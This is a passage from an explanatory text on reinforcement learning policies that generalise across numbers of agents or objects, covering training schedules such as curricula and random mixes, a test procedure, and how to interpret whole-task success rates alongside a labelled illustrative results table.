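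With three agents, the copied policy's gain could come from longer training rather than from copying, because it had trained for 30,000 episodes and the comparison team for only 10,000. Both teams collected almost the same number of objects, but the comparison team lost more reward, probably to collisions. With five agents, the comparison team trained longer, for 50,000 episodes, and the copied team still came within 4% of its reward.

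Takahagi and colleagues also trained the best copied policy further. With five agents, 5,000 more episodes gave a reward 2.5% higher than 50,000 episodes of training from scratch. They describe this as a reduction in training of up to 90%. Counting the 30,000 episodes that produced the original policy, the reduction is 30% for a single new team size, though one original policy can serve several sizes. The team size changed by only one agent in either direction, and in this task each agent mostly works in its own region.

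### When a new size needs a new strategy

Suppose several robots carry cubes from one room to another. A short corridor takes a robot 10 seconds, plus 4 seconds for each other robot in it. A long corridor always takes 20 seconds. With two robots, the best plan is for both to take the short corridor, for a total travel time of 28 seconds. Sending one through the long corridor raises the total to 30. With five robots, the best plan sends two through the short corridor and three through the long one, for a total of 88 seconds. If all five take the short corridor, the total is 130.

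A team trained with two robots correctly learns to avoid the long corridor. With five robots, the policy will still send them all the short way if it never learned in training when the long way is better, even if its network accepts any number of teammates, counts them exactly and ignores their order. An encoding can give the policy the information to tell the two situations apart, but the right response has to come from somewhere else, such as training at several sizes, further training at the new size or a planner.

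Opponents make such changes more likely. *Learning Meta Representations for Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2021) gives an example based on Pac-Man, in which players eat food while ghosts chase them. A player does best by watching the ghosts when there are many of them, but by looking for food that few others are heading for when there are many rival players. A player trained only among ghosts has learned to pay attention to the wrong agents for a game with many rivals.

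Their remedy is to learn a set of strategies instead of one. In each training game, they make agents try several patterns of attention to the others, including some that are not the best for that game. The player among ghosts also practises watching its rivals. They prove that, for every new team size, the set can contain an equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own. The proof requires that small changes in strategy have limited effects on the outcome and that the set is large enough. With a set of practical size, the agents may need some further training in the new game.

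## Choosing which counts to train on and which to test

In the corridor example, using the long corridor already reduces total travel time with three robots. It is 48 seconds if two take the short corridor and one takes the long one, against 54 if all three take the short one. Limiting the short corridor to two robots also gives the best plan for five, so a team could learn this rule by training with three. Training should therefore include counts on both sides of any point where the best behaviour changes.

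### One count, a random mix or a growing count

Training at one count is the simplest choice, and Zhou and colleagues' cube-pushing work shows that it can be enough. But the policy then trains on only one size of sum, one spread of attention weights and one degree of crowding, so the data give no way to distinguish a general rule from one that works only at that count.

A random mix draws a new count for each episode. It takes more training steps than it appears to, because episodes with more cubes are longer. If an episode lasts 50 steps per cube and counts from one to six are equally likely, the average episode takes 175 steps, compared with 150 for a fixed three cubes. Six-cube episodes use 29% of all steps and one-cube episodes use 5%. Drawing each count N with probability proportional to 1/N gives every count the same number of steps on average.

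Discounting also shrinks final rewards more in longer episodes. Mattes and colleagues, who drew the number of cubes uniformly from one up to a maximum of six to nine, set the discount factor for each episode to γ = 1 − 3/D, where D is the episode's length in steps. A reward at the end of an episode then keeps e⁻³, or about 5%, of its value, however many cubes there are. With three cubes, D is 1,200 and γ is 0.9975. With the same γ and seven cubes, where D is 2,800, the final reward would have kept only 0.09% of its value.

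A curriculum is a sequence of training tasks that usually starts easy and gets harder, here by adding objects or agents. It gives the policy early successes to build on, but someone has to decide when to move to the next stage. The finished policy has also trained most recently on the last count, so it may perform worse on the others.

### Stacking blocks with a curriculum

In *Towards Practical Multi-Object Manipulation using Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Jabri and colleagues compared all three schedules on one task, in which a simulated arm had to stack up to six 5 cm blocks into a tower. At each time step the arm earned one point for every block within 5 cm of its goal, minus a penalty if the hand stayed close to a finished tower. They trained both an attention-based graph network and an MLP.

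Both networks failed when trained directly on six blocks, and drawing one to six blocks at random for each episode was not enough either. Li and colleagues' curriculum began with moving one block to a goal on the table or in the air, then two blocks, then towers of two, three and so on up to six. They moved to the next stage by hand when the success rate was high enough. With this curriculum, the graph network learned to stack six blocks but the MLP did not, so the schedule helped only a network that could reuse what it had learned about fewer blocks.

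The table compares the results with those of Nair and colleagues (2017), who had used human demonstrations.

| Tower height | Li and colleagues | Training steps | Nair and colleagues | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 93% | 23 million | 91% | 850 million |
| 5 blocks | 84% | 27 million | 50% | 1,000 million |
| 6 blocks | 75% | 30 million | 32% | 2,300 million |

The policy had trained on six blocks, the last stage of the curriculum, so its 75% success rate there does not measure extrapolation. To test extrapolation, Li and colleagues gave the policy from each stage more blocks without further training. It could stack one extra block, but success dropped sharply with two or more. They show these results only in charts.

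The same policies did better when the extra blocks went into two or three separate towers, and their success rate held up with two extra blocks. These towers were lower for the same number of blocks, so part of the drop came from the difficulty of balancing a tall tower. Training on more blocks did not always help. On pyramids of five and six blocks, the policy trained on towers of four did better than the one trained on towers of six, which may have specialised in placing blocks straight on top of one another.

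Li and colleagues ran the curriculum with three random seeds and every other method with one, so the random mix's failure is weaker evidence than the curriculum's success. They suggest that the mix failed because most of its episodes required handling several blocks before the policy could handle one. A mix worked for Mattes and colleagues, but their system started from a skill that could already place a cube. A mix is therefore a reasonable first choice if the policy can earn some reward at most of the counts from the start, and a curriculum is if it can't.

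### Growing a team

In *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Long, Zhou and colleagues (2020) doubled the size of teams by copying each agent, then continued training at the new size. Every agent had its own attention-based policy and critic, so copying gave the new agents starting weights, and the copies could develop differently as training continued.

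Agents that do well in a small team may adapt badly to a large one. One training method selects for adaptability by keeping several teams in parallel. At each doubling of team size, it combines the teams in every possible pair, including each team with a copy of itself, trains all the combinations and keeps the best.

One of their games has as many food locations as agents, and the team earns a reward for each location that an agent occupies. They trained three agents for 50,000 episodes, then trained for another 20,000 episodes each time they doubled the number of agents. The table gives the average share of locations occupied.

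| Agents | Trained only at this size | Doubling | Doubling and selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.2% | 66.2% | 72.3% |
| 6 | 48.8% | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| 12 | 42.4% | 55.0% | 55.2% |
| 24 | 26.9% | 55.6% | 56.8% |

All three columns use the same attention network. With 24 agents, doubling accounts for nearly all of the gain, and selection adds only 1.2 percentage points. Selection mattered more for the team's reward, which it raised from 50.0 to 59.5. It also mattered more in a battle game over resources, where teams of sixteen scored 190 with selection and 109 without it against the same opponents.

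Selection also requires much more training. The final agents and their ancestors trained for 110,000 episodes, but the whole procedure took 510,000 because three parallel teams make six pairs at each doubling. Long and colleagues matched the other methods to the "accumulative" number of episodes but do not specify which total they mean.

*Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) doubles the number of agents gradually by mixing games of both sizes during training. In a batch of 100 games, for instance, 80 might have four agents and 20 might have eight, and the number with eight then grows until all 100 do. Performance dropped significantly when the switch was sudden. The gradual change made training steadier and produced a better final policy, especially when the agents had to push balls onto landmarks.

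Chen and colleagues' full method covered 97.6% of landmarks with 24 agents and 98% with 100, compared with 56.8% for Long and colleagues. Blending the counts cannot explain all of this difference, because Chen and colleagues also used one shared policy instead of 24 separate ones and ordered the starting layouts from easy to hard. When they grew the team from four agents to eight but drew the layouts at random, the team made too little progress because it earned a reward only when it covered every landmark.

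If two counts have to grow, the order in which they grow matters. In a game where agents lock boxes and then return to where they started, Chen and colleagues increased the counts from two agents and two boxes to four of each. Doubling the agents first worked substantially better than doubling the boxes first.

### When more agents make the task easier

Training on small teams first and then adding agents can fail when small teams have the harder task. Zhao, Li and Pajarinen (2022), in *Learning Progress Driven Multi-Agent Curriculum*, tested this kind of curriculum on two games with opposite properties. In the first, eight agents had to cover eight landmarks and received no reward until they covered at least four. Small teams rarely received any reward, so policies trained by adding agents step by step learned nothing useful. Training on random team sizes, which averaged about 11 agents,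 worked well.

In the second game, ten players each choose one of ten actions and earn a reward only if all their choices differ. Random choices succeed half the time with two players and two actions, but only 0.04% of the time with ten players and ten actions. In this game, the gradual curriculum eventually worked, while training on random sizes failed.

Zhao and colleagues also let an algorithm choose the team sizes. It moves towards sizes where the team gets more reward until the average reward passes a threshold, and then towards the target size. This method solved both games and a StarCraft battle of five against five. But a high reward can mean that there is little left to learn. An improved version first favours the sizes where the critic's predictions are least accurate, and it learned faster in all three games.

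All of this shows how to reach one difficult target count rather than cover many. Zhang and colleagues, whose agents learn a set of strategies, trained on teams of 3, 6, 12 and 24 together. Their agents did better on the individual games they were compared on than agents trained on a single size, despite getting a quarter as many episodes at each size. Agents trained with the evolutionary curriculum on the same four sizes were worse at exploiting what the sizes have in common. The two methods differ in more than their schedules, so this is only weak evidence for mixing. If the policy must work at every size, a cautious plan is to use a curriculum to reach the largest training count and then finish with a mix of all the counts.

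Training on a wider mix of counts may not greatly extend the range a policy can handle. Mattes and colleagues trained one set of pyramid policies on one to six cubes and another on one to ten. With twenty cubes, the first set succeeded in 43% of episodes and the second in 19%. The figures come from separate evaluations, and the paper does not present them as a test of the training range, but they show no benefit from the wider range.

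### A test procedure

Suppose the cube robot has trained on two, three and five cubes. The following steps test how well it copes with other counts.

1. Measure success at the training counts first. Nine of the ten baselines that Mattes and colleagues tried failed there, so they could not test extrapolation.
2. Test below, inside and above the training range, for example with one, four, six, eight and twelve cubes. Use new starting layouts at every count, including the training counts.
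3. Vary distractors and task objects separately. Keep three cubes with goals and add zero to six without, then remove the distractors and vary the number of goals. Mambelli and colleagues' policies, trained with zero to three distractors, show how much the first kind of test can depend on training.
4. Decide whether the table grows with the count, and report its size. Mattes and colleagues widened the workspace for their line task so that thirty cubes would fit.
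5. Scale the time limit with the count. Li and colleagues allowed 50 steps per block. A second run with a much longer limit, like the one for WAVE, shows how many failures are timeouts.
6. Run a skill that handles one object at a time, with a simple rule for choosing the next object. If it does as well as the policy, the policy has shown no more than an ability to repeat the skill.
7. Retrain a policy at each test count to get a reference score. If training from scratch fails, as it did for Agarwal and colleagues' six robots, start from a policy for fewer objects.
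8. Train every method several times and report the spread between runs as well as the average.

All methods should receive the same information. In the Karel grid experiment, much of the apparent advantage of programs over networks came from giving the two different inputs.

Testing a few widely spaced counts can miss where a policy breaks. When Mattes and colleagues' gantry built stacks of six, it succeeded in at least 97% of episodes with up to eleven cubes. Success fell to 85% at twelve, when the second stack first needs a sixth cube, and to zero from twenty-four on. Testing only ten and twenty cubes would have shown that success fell, but not that the drop began at twelve.

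The spread between training runs can be larger than the difference between methods. On the wall task with thirty cubes, the gantry's average success rate was 38%, but the three runs ranged from 5% to 85%. Each run's success rate is also an estimate. If the true rate is 50%, a test of 60 episodes usually lands within about 13 percentage points of it. Even zero successes in 60 episodes are consistent with a true rate of almost 5%.

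### What whole-task success hides

Errors compound as cubes are added, as they did in the pushing tests from camera images. A policy that delivers each cube with probability 0.95, independently of the others, delivers all N with probability 0.95ᴺ. If deliveries are not independent and the average share of delivered cubes is p, the probability of delivering all N can be anywhere from max(0, 1 − N(1 − p)) to p.

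| Cubes | Share delivered | Whole-task success if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 12 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.95 |

If a robot delivers 95% of the cubes on average, its task completion rate is highest when it delivers every cube in 95% of episodes and none in the rest, perhaps because the gripper sometimes jams at the start. The rate is lowest when the failures are spread over as many episodes as possible. With thirty cubes, a policy that always leaves one or two undelivered can deliver 95% on average and never complete the task.

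The share p of objects at their goals at the end of an episode is therefore the first figure to report beside whole-task success. Comparing pᴺ with the measured success shows how the failures are distributed. If the measured success is well above pᴺ, failures cluster in certain episodes or training runs. If it is well below, failures are spread out, and many episodes fail by one or two objects.

Independence fails in several common situations. In a stack, a missing lower block makes every goal above it unreachable. In a crowded scene, delivering one cube can knock another off its goal, as happened more and more often with WAVE. Two robots that go to the same landmark leave another landmark uncovered. Under a time limit, a policy that retries a failed cube has less time left for the others.

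If a paper reports only whole-task success S with N objects, the N-th root of S gives an equivalent success rate per object. For Li and colleagues' towers, this rate is 0.982 with four blocks, 0.966 with five and 0.953 with six. In a stack, it can be read as the average chance of adding the next block once the ones below are in place, even if the placements aren't independent. If the four-block rate had held, success with six blocks would have been 90% instead of 75%. Compounding therefore explains only a small part of the fall from 93% with four blocks, and the rest comes from lower reliability per block.

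The root also helps compare papers that define success differently. Mattes and colleagues' survey includes PAIR, a method with a 95.5% success rate at stacking six cubes, but that rate covers only one target cube per episode. If each cube were placed successfully at that rate, independently of the others, all six would be placed 76% of the time, about the same as Li and colleagues' result.

Returns need a correction too, since a reward summed over objects grows with the count. Dividing by N gives the return per object. A further step places it between a random policy and the retrained policy at the same count:

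(policy − random) / (retrained − random)

If, with twelve cubes, random actions score 10, a retrained policy scores 50, and the tested policy scores 40, then the tested policy's normalized score is (40 − 10)/(50 − 10) = 0.75. This score is only meaningful if the retrained policy has learned the task.

Long and colleagues instead rescaled rewards so that the worst method at each size scored 0 and the best scored 1. Their own method scored 1 in the food game at every size, although the share of locations its agents occupied fell from 72.3% with three agents to 56.8% with 24. They also doubled the largest training team by copying its agents, without further training, and their method had a large advantage. They report that test on the same kind of scale, which ranks the methods but does not show how much performance the larger team kept.

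### Reading a results table

The numbers below are invented. A set-based policy was trained on two, three and five cubes, each with a goal, and the time limit grew with the number of cubes. Each entry is the average of three training runs with 100 test episodes each, and the brackets give the lowest and highest run.

| Cubes | Policy, whole task | Policy, share delivered | One-cube skill, whole task | Retrained at this count, whole task | Padded MLP, whole task |
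|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 (0.55–0.95) | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.91 (0.89–0.93) | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.88 (0.85–0.91) | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.86 (0.83–0.89) | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.77 (0.70–0.83) | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 0.34 (0.10–0.62) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The table supports the claim that the policy extrapolates from five cubes to eight. The policy learned to handle its training counts, and the share of cubes it delivers stays at 0.97. Whole-task success falls from 0.91 with three cubes to 0.77 with eight, but 0.97⁸ is about 0.78, so compounding per-cube failures explain the fall. The retrained policy does about as well. Repeating the one-cube skill reaches only 0.45, so the policy has learned something more about handling several cubes.

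At twelve cubes there is a real loss. If the share had stayed at 0.97, whole-task success would have been about 0.69, but the share fell to 0.88 and success to 0.34. Success is still above 0.88¹², or 0.22, because the failures cluster in the weaker training runs. The retrained policy scored only 0.05, so it failed to learn the task. Its score does not show how well a policy could do at twelve cubes, so it is not evidence that the original policy is close to the best possible or that the task is too hard for any policy.

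The table doesn't support the claim that the policy works with any number of cubes up to eight, because one training run succeeded in only 55% of single-cube episodes, while the one-cube skill reached 98%. It also doesn't show that the set-based policy extrapolates better than the padded MLP, which had already failed at three cubes. Every cube had a goal, so the table contains no evidence that the policy can ignore a distractor.
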